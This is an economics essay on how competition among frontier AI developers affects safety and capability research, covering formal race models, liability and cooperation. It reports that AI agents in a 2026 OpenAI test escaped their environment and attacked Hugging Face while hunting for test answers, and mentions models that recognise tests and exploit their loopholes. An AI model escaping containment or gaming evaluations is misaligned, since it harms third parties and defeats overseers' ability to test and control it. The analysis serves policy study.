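Scarce computing capacity may be keeping margins up. Undercutting a rival is profitable only if a firm can serve the customers it wins, and Anthropic was already paying extra for capacity at short notice. If so, margins could fall when the capacity developers have ordered comes into use, even if the number of developers and the gap between them stay the same.

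Customers can also leave fairly easily. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, with a smaller part from subscriptions. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) points out that these customers can leave at any time. However, Rijo gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900 per cent, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

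### More than two firms, with money from elsewhere

At least four companies compete at or near the AI frontier, so Gilbert and colleagues' extension of the model to several firms fits better than the two-firm original. But Korinek and Vipra argue that economies of scale may concentrate the market, because a larger company can spread the cost of training over more customers. They took xAI's quick rise as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter, but the amount needed has grown. Anthropic expects to spend $70 billion on computing in the next 12 months, according to Ortutay.

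Outside money allows developers to spend far more on research than they earn. Anthropic's share sale raised $81 billion, nearly all of it for the company itself, and Cordle's *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion. Epoch AI found that banks and funds also appear willing to lend against Anthropic's promises of future payments, at least when established suppliers such as Google and Broadcom accept part of the risk. This easy access to finance puts AI developers closer to the model than most firms are.

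The borrowing and the long contracts also make falling behind more financially damaging. Anthropic has committed to spend about $900 billion, mostly on computing, and Tully calculates that 70 per cent of its main contracts by value cannot be cancelled. A developer that lost its customers would still have to pay these bills. That gives a firm level with its rivals more reason to get ahead and a laggard more reason to catch up, as long as lenders and investors support it.

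Some developers belong to companies with other sources of profit. Google can pay for its AI research out of its other businesses even if it loses money on AI. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could give Llama away because this did not reduce its main income, which comes from advertising. Such a company may hold down its rivals' profits without caring much about its own profit from AI, a case the inverted-U model does not allow for.

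Three of Anthropic's suppliers each own or have invested in one of its rivals. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud, and its other suppliers include SpaceX and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. All three earn money when Anthropic grows and would lose a large customer if they drove it out. This could soften the rivalry, unlike in the 2005 model, where firms have no such stake in each other.

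### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now help to build their successors, which could be the most important departure from the 2005 model. That model limits a lead to one step, but a lead could grow by itself if a better AI system speeds up its owner's research.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan built around this feedback, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic wrote in the amended version that it may "imminently" reach the threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This passage is in the risk section, where exaggeration is less useful, though a company selling shares has a reason to make its technology sound powerful.

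Faster research does not necessarily make a lead last longer. Suppose two developers each improve by one step a year, and one is six months, or half a step, ahead. At a certain level of ability, AI help doubles the speed of research. The leader reaches that level first and moves at two steps a year for six months, so it is a full step ahead when the laggard reaches the same level. The gap in ability has doubled, but the laggard is still six months behind, because its research now speeds up in the same way.

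Customers pay for more capable models, so the wider gap could still bring the leader much higher profits. The laggard could also lose its investors before it reached the faster stage. But copying would shorten the delay, and a leader that sells its best model lets rivals use it for their own research. A leader could prevent that by keeping the model to itself, and outsiders would then be slow to notice how far ahead it was.

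### Whether the frontier counts as level

The frontier AI developers count as level in the products they sell. Several have models of similar quality, and the lead has passed from one to another within months. The evidence for this is good for late 2024 and thinner for late 2026. How level they are inside their laboratories is much less certain, and is the most important comparison if AI systems are starting to speed up research.

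The developers are much less equal in users, revenue and computing power. In 2024, OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than rivals with similar models, because it started early. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that Anthropic had significantly less at the end of 2025. Six months later, Axios judged Anthropic to be in the lead, so more chips do not guarantee a lead. But if research comes to depend mainly on how many AI systems a company can run, differences in computing power could make a level industry unlevel.

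## What a developer gains from being ahead on safety

The escape-competition effect gives AI developers with similar models a reason to get ahead of each other, and one might try to do so by being safer. If customers rewarded safety, competition among the leading developers would increase safety research as well as capability research.

### When a safety lead pays

A safety lead earns money only if buyers can tell which model is safer and care enough to pay more for it or switch to it. Rivals must also take long enough to catch up that the lead repays the cost of the research. If an unsafe model would harm people who are not customers, something other than the market has to make the developer pay for that harm.

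Suppose a company's customer-service assistant makes a mistake in one conversation in a thousand, and each mistake costs the company $50 on average. A model that makes half as many mistakes saves the company 2.5 cents per conversation, or $25,000 a month on a million conversations, and the company would pay up to that much extra for it. If the mistakes cost strangers $50 each instead, the company would save nothing and pay nothing extra.

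The three kinds of safety work do very differently on these conditions:

| Condition | Safety that improves the product | Protection of outsiders | General alignment knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers can observe it | Partly, through use and tests | Rarely, since accidents are rare and some happen before release | Only through its effects on products |
| Buyers pay for it | Yes, if mistakes cost them money | Hardly at all | Only if it improves the product |
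| Rivals are slow to copy it | Partly, since data and methods can stay secret | Written policies spread fast, working safeguards more slowly | No, once somebody publishes it |
| Harm to others costs the developer | Matters less, since the buyer bears most of the harm | Depends on law and reputation | Depends on law and reputation |

Even product safety is hard for buyers to observe. A buyer can count an assistant's mistakes only after choosing it, and only if the mistakes are common. For rare mistakes, the buyer has to rely on tests, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. If buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, both can charge the same price, and the careless one has lower costs.

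### What customers choose

The best evidence that customers pay for reliability comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of its traffic, found that two of Anthropic's Claude models were among the most used even though they cost nearly $2 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Across all models, a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. The study takes this as a sign that customers prefer quality and reliability when the stakes are high.

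But better models usually cost more, so a comparison across models mixes the effects of price and ability. Customers may have chosen Claude because it writes good code, in which case their choice would be evidence for a capability lead.

Later figures from the same marketplace are less encouraging. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models, which only their developers can run or license, handled about 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025. They cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, against $0.23 for open models that performed about 90 per cent as well. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American developers had only 23 per cent of the traffic, though their use was still growing. The two shares cover slightly different groups of models, and OpenRouter's customers can switch models more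 easily than a large company with a contract. Neither share measures how safe customers thought the models were. Still, much of the market's growth since 2025 has gone to cheaper models.

Surveys and experiments with consumers mostly ask about privacy, which is easier to describe than safety in general. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) asked people to choose between hypothetical subscription plans that differed in price, whether staff read the conversations, whether the developer trained its models on them, and whether the answers contained advertising. Price was the main reason for 38 per cent of choices, and the study concludes that privacy can set a plan apart but cannot make up for a high price.

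*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) found more willingness to pay. Participants could bid for a label that guaranteed no data leak, and on average they bid close to what the protection was worth. Those who used the personalised AI service bid more than the protection was worth. But the label removed all doubt about a leak, and the cost of a leak was easy to calculate. A real developer cannot offer such a guarantee, and few buyers could work out what an accident would cost them.

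Trust may bring in customers without raising the price they will accept. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey, found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay a monthly fee for an AI service (odds ratio 1.52). Among those willing to pay, trust had no clear link with the amount. Gaining customers would still be a reason to invest in safety, since an AI developer earns a good margin on each extra one. But all this evidence is about protecting the buyer, and none of these studies tested whether customers would pay to protect strangers.

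### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic has made the best-known case that safety and competition can support each other. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a "race to the top" in which companies compete to build safer systems (Fortune, 2025).

One gain is commercial, since a developer that could explain what its models do would reach customers that a developer with more capable but opaque models could not. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argues that businesses avoid AI for some high-stakes financial work because nobody can see inside the models and put limits on their mistakes. Mortgage lenders also face a legal barrier, because they must explain their decisions. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability research into "a unique advantage", and that rivals who dislike the idea should invest in the research too.

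This is a good argument for research that benefits the buyer directly and whose results the buyer can check. It is weaker for research that only reveals dangers to others. Anthropic also publishes much of its safety research, which lets rivals catch up sooner.

The race to the top also relies on rivals copying each other. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more capable models. In its own assessment, Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, and that California, New York and the European Union later began to require published safety frameworks. Faster copying benefits the public but reduces what the first company earns from its lead. A company in Anthropic's position must therefore either care about more than profit or expect to gain in some other way.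 For example, when its practices become law, its rivals have to bear costs that it already pays.

Working safeguards take longer to copy than a policy document. Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards, including filters that block requests for help with biological weapons, in May 2025, about 20 months after it published the policy that called for them. Some other companies have since built similar filters.

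The policy also shows how far a single company will go on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version of the policy dropped that unilateral promise. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that such commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic says that the safeguards it introduced in 2025 came at a reasonable cost, but that those for much more capable models may be impossible without collective action. So its lead on safety has lasted where it could add safeguards without falling behind on capability.

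Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT but chose to wait, with "real commercial consequences". Its reputation for safety may have later helped it win business customers, but its models were also among the most capable, and nobody has separated the two effects.

### The worked example with a smaller prize

The 2005 model can show what happens when a safety lead earns something, but less than a capability lead. The capability example gave a leader a profit of 0.2. Suppose that a lead in safety is worth a quarter of that, so π₁ is 0.05, and keep the copying rate h at 0.2. The example is only an illustration, because no data support the figure of a quarter. It also gives safety its own budget, so safety work never slows down capability research. (In reality it takes time, which may cost a developer its place in the race.)

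The formulas for research by level firms and laggards are the same as before:

| Competition (Δ) | Research by each level firm (n₀) | Research by a laggard (n₋₁) | Share of industries that are unlevel | Total safety innovation | Total capability innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 41% | 0.236 | 0.496 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 52% | 0.269 | 0.511 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 59% | 0.283 | 0.504 |

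Safety innovation rises with competition over the whole range and is about half as high as capability innovation. It would follow an inverted U only if a safety lead were worth more than about 2.3h², which is 0.092 here, or 46 per cent of the value of a capability lead.

A smaller prize therefore produces less safety research, but removes the part of the curve where competition reduces that research. The result depends heavily on the copying rate, h. If rivals take six months on average to copy a safety improvement, as they roughly did with Anthropic's written policy, h is 2 a year. At the toughest competition, a level firm's research rate then drops from 0.17 to 0.025, or from one safety advance in about six years to one in 40 years on average. Total safety innovation still rises with competition, from 0.05 to 0.10, but it is very low.

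In the example, a developer that is level with its rival in both the capability and safety races spends 10.6 per cent of its research spending on safety when competition is weakest and 12.4 per cent when it is toughest. For a developer that is behind in both, the share falls from 12.2 to 6.5 per cent. The exact figures depend on the invented prize, but tougher competition would raise the share for level firms whenever the safety prize is smaller than the capability prize. Competition should therefore be worst for safety at developers that are already behind.

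### Competition among a developer's customers

Competition among the businesses that buy AI models can affect safety even if the developers themselves face little competition. Nikita Tsoy models this in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, where one developer, called the provider, sells access to its model to several client firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency would bear the cost.

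The provider first decides how much safety data to collect and train on. It then negotiates a fee with each client. Each client may add safety data of its own, and finally the clients compete for customers. A client's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b is the extra cost from accidents that more data would prevent. The client's own data is k and the provider's is n. The exponent ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data is less relevant to the client's business. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the client's. The exponent β (beta) sets how fast accidents decline. If β is 1, doubling the effective data halves the preventable cost, and if β is 0.5, halving it takes four times as much data. This form comes from scaling laws, the regular patterns by which AI models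 improve with more data.

Tsoy proves that clients invest more in safety than would maximise the profit of the whole industry. When one client has fewer accidents, it can sell more cheaply and take customers from the others. Let m be the number of clients and σ (sigma) the similarity of their products, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. A small cut in one client's accident costs then raises its own profit by

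(2 + σ(m − 2)) / (2 − σ)

times as much as it raises the industry's profit. With five clients and a σ of 0.8, the ratio is about 3.7. If β is 1, each client that collects its own data then aims for nearly twice as much safety data as would be best for them all together. This is close to the escape-competition effect, with safety as the means of escape.

Competition also leaves each client with fewer sales over which to spread the cost of safety. With the same σ and β, and no help from the provider, each client collects about 20 per cent less data with five clients than with two, and about 38 per cent less with ten. Clients can therefore invest more than is best for the industry and still invest less as competition increases.

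The provider has the opposite incentive. Its safety data helps every client at once, so the data earns more as the provider serves more clients. With enough clients, the provider collects so much that clients stop collecting any. Total safety investment therefore follows a U as the number of clients grows, the reverse of the curve that Aghion and colleagues proposed for innovation. It falls while clients still collect data at the margin, and rises once the provider collects all of it.

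The amount of data that clients aim for also follows a U as their products become more similar, but a lopsided one. With five clients and a β of 1, the amount falls by about 26 per cent as σ rises from 0 to 0.82, then recovers by only about 1 per cent as the products become identical. If the provider charges by the token, its own investment falls steadily as the products become more alike.

The provider may also invest too little, because it bears the full cost of its data and negotiates for only part of the benefit. For example, if ρ is 0.5, a provider that has half of the bargaining power, charges by subscription, and faces clients who would still collect some data of their own collects a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry. The clients would together pay for more, but they negotiate one by one after the provider has chosen how much to collect, so nobody arranges a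 joint payment.

All this concerns competition among clients. Tsoy argues in an appendix that having several providers would lower their fees and leave investment unchanged if clients cannot switch freely. This seems to hold only if each provider keeps as many clients as before. If three providers split 12 clients equally, each has a third as many clients to spread its safety data over. With β at 1 and ρ at 0.5, a provider that supplies all the safety data would then collect a little under half as much as a single provider serving all 12. Competition between providers could therefore reduce safety investment in Tsoy's model, even though competition between clients sometimes increases it. Clients who move to a free open-weight model also lose the benefit of the provider's later safety work.

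The model covers only ordinary errors that become rarer with more training data, not catastrophic risks. It also assumes that safety data never makes an AI model less useful. Its results therefore apply to safety that improves the product, and are of little use for understanding accidents that harm people who aren't customers.

### Making the developer pay for harm to others

Liability law can give developers the incentive for safety that buyers do not. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and reduces the chance of an accident from 5 to 1 per cent, and the accident would do $500 million of damage to outsiders. The safeguard prevents $20 million of expected damage, twice what it costs. A developer that never pays for such damage gains nothing from the safeguard. One that always pays in full saves $20 million in expected damages, so it buys the safeguard. If victims recover their losses only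 40 per cent of the time, the developer saves $8 million and does not buy it. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so liability is weakest for the largest disasters.

A recent case shows why pressure from buyers is not enough. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from an environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, and said they had reached five customer datasets. OpenAI said the attack had not affected its own customers' data or its products. Its customers therefore had little direct reason to leave or ask for a lower price.

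California sued OpenAI in November after the Hugging Face hack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the hack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI put growth before safety. It argues that people who rely on the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments. In economic terms, the state wants companies that test unsafely to bear the cost. No court has ruled on these claims yet. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major developer has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press).

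The strength of the incentive depends on how the court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests. If 80 incidents counted as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, or about 16 minutes of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. If the court instead found that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted each user as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, but that may not amount to much for a company that lost more than its entire revenue in 2025. An order to change how OpenAI tests models could cost it far more by slowing its research.

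The case also bears on whether buyers can judge safety, because California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. If companies have to pay heavily for false safety claims, buyers have more reason to believe the claims that companies still make, and a careful developer can charge for being careful. But OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, and a company that expects lawsuits may look for fewer problems or say less about them. Whether liability improves safety therefore depends partly on whether the law also requires disclosure.

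Other suits concern harm to users themselves. Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbot, and the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company put speed to market ahead of users' safety. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes private claims that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early. Such suits matter when customers cannot judge a product's danger before using it.

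Tsoy's model suggests that the type of liability also matters. If a regulator moves part of the clients' existing liability to the provider, safety does not change, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. New liability encourages safety work by making accidents more expensive, but it also discourages that work by lowering everyone's profits. The first effect is larger if safety work can prevent most of the harm. If most of the harm would happen anyway, the liability works more like a tax on using AI.

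### Research that rivals share

Liability gives a company little reason to produce general alignment knowledge, because the company can wait for someone else to find the method. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) gives a standard economic model of this problem, in which two firms first do research and then compete in selling the same product. Research that cuts a firm's own unit cost by x also cuts its rival's by sx, where s is the spillover, between 0 and 1.

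A firm sells more when its own costs fall and less when its rival's costs fall, and its own costs matter twice as much. If each extra unit sold lowers the price by 1, one firm's research changes its rival's sales by

(2s − 1)x / 3

A firm's research reduces its rival's sales when the spillover s is below one half and increases them when s is above one half. Firms that plan their research together take this effect into account, while firms that decide alone ignore it. Joint planning therefore leads to less research than competition when spillovers are small and more when they are large.

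Suppose the highest price any buyer would pay is 100 above the firms' initial cost, and research that cuts costs by x costs 2x². The formulas then give:

| Spillover (s) | Each firm's cost cut from its own research, deciding alone | The same, planning together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 12.2 |

Joint research should therefore help most with general alignment methods, which rivals can use almost in full once they are public. Joint planning could reduce work on reliability that a developer can keep to itself, because partners would stop trying to take each other's customers. The model does not cover safeguards that protect outsiders, because they do not lower the cost of the product. Rivals could cooperate to make such safeguards cheaper, but they could also agree on weak ones.

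In the example, an agreement to share results that raised the spillover from 0.2 to 0.8 would make each firm cut its own research by a third. Each firm's own research and what it learns from its rival would together lower its costs by 13.6 with or without the agreement, so sharing alone would only save money on research. If the firms also planned their research together, each firm's costs would fall by 22.

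The main body for cooperation among AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members. The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary information-sharing agreement among its members, though few details are public. It can spread knowledge and pay for research that no member would fund alone. But each member still decides how much to spend on its own safety research, so in the model's terms the Forum does more to raise the spillover than to plan research jointly. Felstead thinks direct agreements between developers could go further, with binding commitments, shared computing power and tests of each other's models.

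Competition law makes developers cautious about agreements to collaborate on safety. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that American law already treats joint research fairly leniently. Under a statute on cooperative research, courts weigh its benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it outright. But in December 2024 the antitrust authorities withdrew their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Anthropic has asked for clearer rules. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain this, though both companies also had commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from a rival.

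The statute does not protect agreements that restrict output. If several developers agreed to stop work on a type of model until they had made it safe, a court could treat that as rivals agreeing to produce less. Yet a careful developer loses time while its rivals carry on, and a joint pause would address that problem, which shared research cannot remove.

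## When safety research costs time in a race

In the 2005 model, every firm does one kind of research and gets ahead by doing more of it. An AI developer has to divide its research between capability and safety, which need the same people, chips and time. Tougher competition can still make evenly matched rivals try harder to get ahead, but they may do so by moving resources from safety to capability.

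Most models of how developers choose between safety and speed in an AI race assume a first-mover advantage, meaning a lasting gain in customers or data from releasing before rivals. They also assume that the risk of disaster grows when developers hurry.

### Splitting a budget as rivals arrive

Suppose each firm in a race has 100 researchers and puts x of them on speed and the rest on safety. A firm's chance of winning the market is its share of all the speed researchers in the industry. A faster winner has a better product, so the market is worth more to it, in proportion to x. The chance that the product causes no disaster equals the share of researchers on safety. A firm that loses the race or causes a disaster earns nothing. With X as the industry's total number of speed researchers, expected profit is proportional to

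(x / X) × x × (100 − x)

With n identical firms, raising x by 1 per cent raises the first term by 1 − 1/n per cent, since x is part of X, and the middle term by 1 per cent. It lowers the last term by x/(100 − x) per cent. Each firm adds speed researchers until the two gains together equal the loss, which gives a safety share of n/(3n − 1).

| Firms | Safety share | Safety researchers in the industry, if each firm has 100 researchers | Safety researchers in the industry, if the firms split 300 researchers |
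|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 150 |
| 2 | 40% | 80 | 120 |
| 3 | 37.5% | 113 | 113 |
| 4 | 36.4% | 145 | 109 |
| 5 | 35.7% | 179 | 107 |

The safety share falls with each new rival, and most of the drop comes with the first. The number of safety researchers in the industry rises if each new firm brings its own money and falls if the firms divide a fixed pool. Neither column peaks at an intermediate number of firms.

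The split also depends on how much a small lead matters. In the table, a firm with twice as many speed researchers as its rival has twice the rival's odds of winning. If the same lead gave it eight times the odds, three competing firms would each put only 25 per cent of their researchers on safety, while a firm with no rivals would still put half on safety.

### More rivals can mean more danger or less

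*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

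If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth es. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and four teams choose one quarter.

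The result changes when teams know more. Suppose μ is 4, so that capability matters much more than cutting corners, and enmity is one half. The formulas for the three cases then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 3.1% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 0% | 3.1% | 22.1% |
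| 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |
| 6 | 0% | 6.4% | 30.6% |

When each team knows only its own capability, the race is safest with three or four teams. Only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes the winner less likely to be weak. But each weak team also takes larger risks as the number of rivals grows, and beyond four teams this effect outweighs the first. The safety peak at an intermediate number of teams requires private information and a technology in which skill counts for more than haste, and a single team with no rivals would still be safer than any race.

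Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that the worst number of competitors is two. In the model, each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any player goes past an unknown limit, a catastrophe hits everyone. A player's chance of winning the prize is its x^α divided by the sum of everyone's x^α, where x is how loose a player's restrictions are. When α (alpha) is high, a small advantage nearly decides the contest.

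A player who is more careful than the most reckless one loses strength without making anyone safer, so all players choose the same level of recklessness. The player who values winning most determines that level. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium (no player gains by changing its choice alone), but safer equilibria may also exist.

Polborn illustrates the result with a case in which risk rises in a straight line with looseness and winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe costs. His formula for the safest outcome makes sure that no player gains from being slightly more reckless. It does not check larger jumps, which can pay when there are several players. Checking those as well gives the following chances of catastrophe:

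| Players | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40.5% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 39.1% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34.4% |

His conclusion holds, but when α is high, extra players reduce risk much less than his formula implies. For ten players at an α of 30, the formula gives a risk of 21 per cent, but the correct figure is 34. A single developer would take no risk, so safety is highest with no competition, lowest with two players, and then recovers slowly as more join, which makes the relationship a U rather than an inverted U.

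The disagreement comes from what the players stand to lose. In Polborn's example, a catastrophe is far worse than losing the contest, and it harms a player equally however many others it hits. Adding players therefore barely changes the harm a player risks by being reckless, but it makes a small increase in recklessness less likely to win the prize. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when enmity is at its maximum, a disaster is no worse for a team than a rival's success, so a team that is likely to lose has little reason to be careful.

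### When firms race towards a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Speed raises a firm's chance of arriving first, and safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom. When the industry has more firms, it puts a larger share of its fixed pool of resources into speed, as in the last column of the researcher example, and the risk of doom once AGI arrives goes up.

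There is also a critical number of firms, below which they expect to profit from reaching AGI. Above it, they expect a loss but race anyway. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical value. Below it, more resources can make AGI safer, because firms that expect to profit from AGI spend part of the money on protecting that profit. Above it, more resources make AGI more dangerous.

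Safety could therefore follow an inverted U if the first few rivals attract a lot of new investment, improving while the number of firms is below the critical value and worsening above it. The improvement would have to come from the new investment, since more firms with the same total resources always shift work towards speed. New investment is a realistic assumption, given the developers' huge share sales and loans. It is much harder to know whether four or five leading developers are below the critical value.

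*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar range of conditions, which it calls the "suicide region", in which firms deploy as fast as they can despite an expected loss. This happens when the winner takes a large prize and later firms get little. Sharing the prize weakens the motive to be first, and well-designed liability can deter unsafe deployment. So the size of the first-mover advantage may matter as much as the number of firms.

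### Knowing how close a rival is

In the race between teams with random capabilities, more information made disaster more likely. When every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team can set its safety level to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. With an enmity of one half, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 40 per cent, and a lead near zero allows almost none.

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) point out that this result depends on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In their model of two competitors, a lead only makes victory more likely, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much more.

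Competitors who learn that they are far apart in capability compete less and spend more on safety, while those who learn that they are close cut corners. The second effect is larger in a highly decisive race, which makes openness about capabilities dangerous. In a less decisive race, openness is often safer than secrecy, because most pairs of competitors are not close, and competitors who don't know where they stand keep taking risks. The frontier developers have released similar models, so they are among the close pairs.

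Emery and colleagues also allow the loser's carelessness to cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety work matters more, because losers tend to be the weaker competitors, who cut corners most, and because each side can rely on the other's safety work instead of doing its own.

More decisive races were at least as dangerous under most of the conditions examined. So if tougher competition means a more decisive race, safety in this model falls steadily, with no peak. The model cannot show what effect a third or fourth competitor would have.

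### Releasing first or letting a rival go first

A developer can also save time by releasing a model before testing is finished. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model this with two firms and two periods. A firm can release in the first period, which reveals whether its technology is safe, or spend that period testing, which may miss a danger. A firm that releases alone in the first period keeps more than half of the market if its rival enters later. Possible reasons include user data, AI models that help build the next model, and the difficulty of switching suppliers. The two technologies may share faults because developers build them in similar ways.

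In an example with invented numbers, a safe product earns 100 per period from the whole market, an unsafe one costs its maker 420 in damages, and the chance that a product is safe is 80 per cent. Releasing at once loses 4 on average in the first period (80 − 84). Testing would reveal every fault, so the two firms together do best by waiting.

But suppose the first mover keeps 60 per cent of the market instead of 50, and both products are safe with a probability of 72 per cent. Moving first then brings an extra 7.2 later, more than the 4 it costs. Both firms release early, each loses 2 on average, and neither gains any market share. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

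If the first mover kept only 55 per cent, the gain would be 3.6, and neither firm would go first. A firm that expected its rival to release early would still do the same, because the two would split the market and each would bear an expected loss of only 2. The firms could then both wait, or both rush for fear of missing out, depending on what each expected of the other.

The opposite can happen when testing is poor. Suppose testing reveals nothing, the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, and releasing an unsafe one causes a loss of 700. An early release loses 60 on average and brings 80 in the second period if the firms share what they learn, for a joint gain of 20. But a firm that releases first on its own gets only 60 per cent of the 80, so it expects to lose 12, while its rival learns from the release and earns the other 32. Each firm therefore waits for the other, and neither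 releases its product.

Choi and colleagues find that as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the race to the bottom gives way to free-riding. At still higher risk, neither firm would release early even if the two cooperated. Choi and colleagues judge these outcomes by the firms' joint profit, so a delay caused by free-riding may still be good for society if an accident would do enormous harm to outsiders.

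Choi and colleagues' model always has two firms, so competition varies only through the size of the first-mover advantage. A larger advantage always makes early release more attractive, so testing before release does not peak at an intermediate level of competition. The right amount of liability can align the firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm still gains by going first, so they see a case for regulating releases directly.

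### Slowing down when a disaster would hit everyone

A shared risk of disaster gives even rivals a reason to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. Each month of development raises a firm's profit but also risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Suppose another month would add 1 per cent to the profit of a firm whose rival never got started, and 4 per cent to the profit of a firm with a level rival. The first firm stops once the risk reaches 1 per cent a month. Two level firms that can instantly see each other's decisions stop when the risk is between 1 and 4 per cent a month.

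This limit holds because a firm that stops knows its rival will see it and stop too. Both firms may race until a disaster happens if each can detect the other's stop only after a long delay, or if each thinks the other might be a reckless firm that never stops. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which firms can pause and resume. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and of institutions, rises at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. Disaster can happen only while the leading firm is above the threshold. Suppose each firm's profit grows by 10 per cent a year if both race, and the threshold rises at 60 per cent of racing speed. If both firms keep pace with the threshold instead, their profits grow by 6 per cent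 a year, so both do better by keeping pace when the effective risk from racing is above 4 per cent a year.

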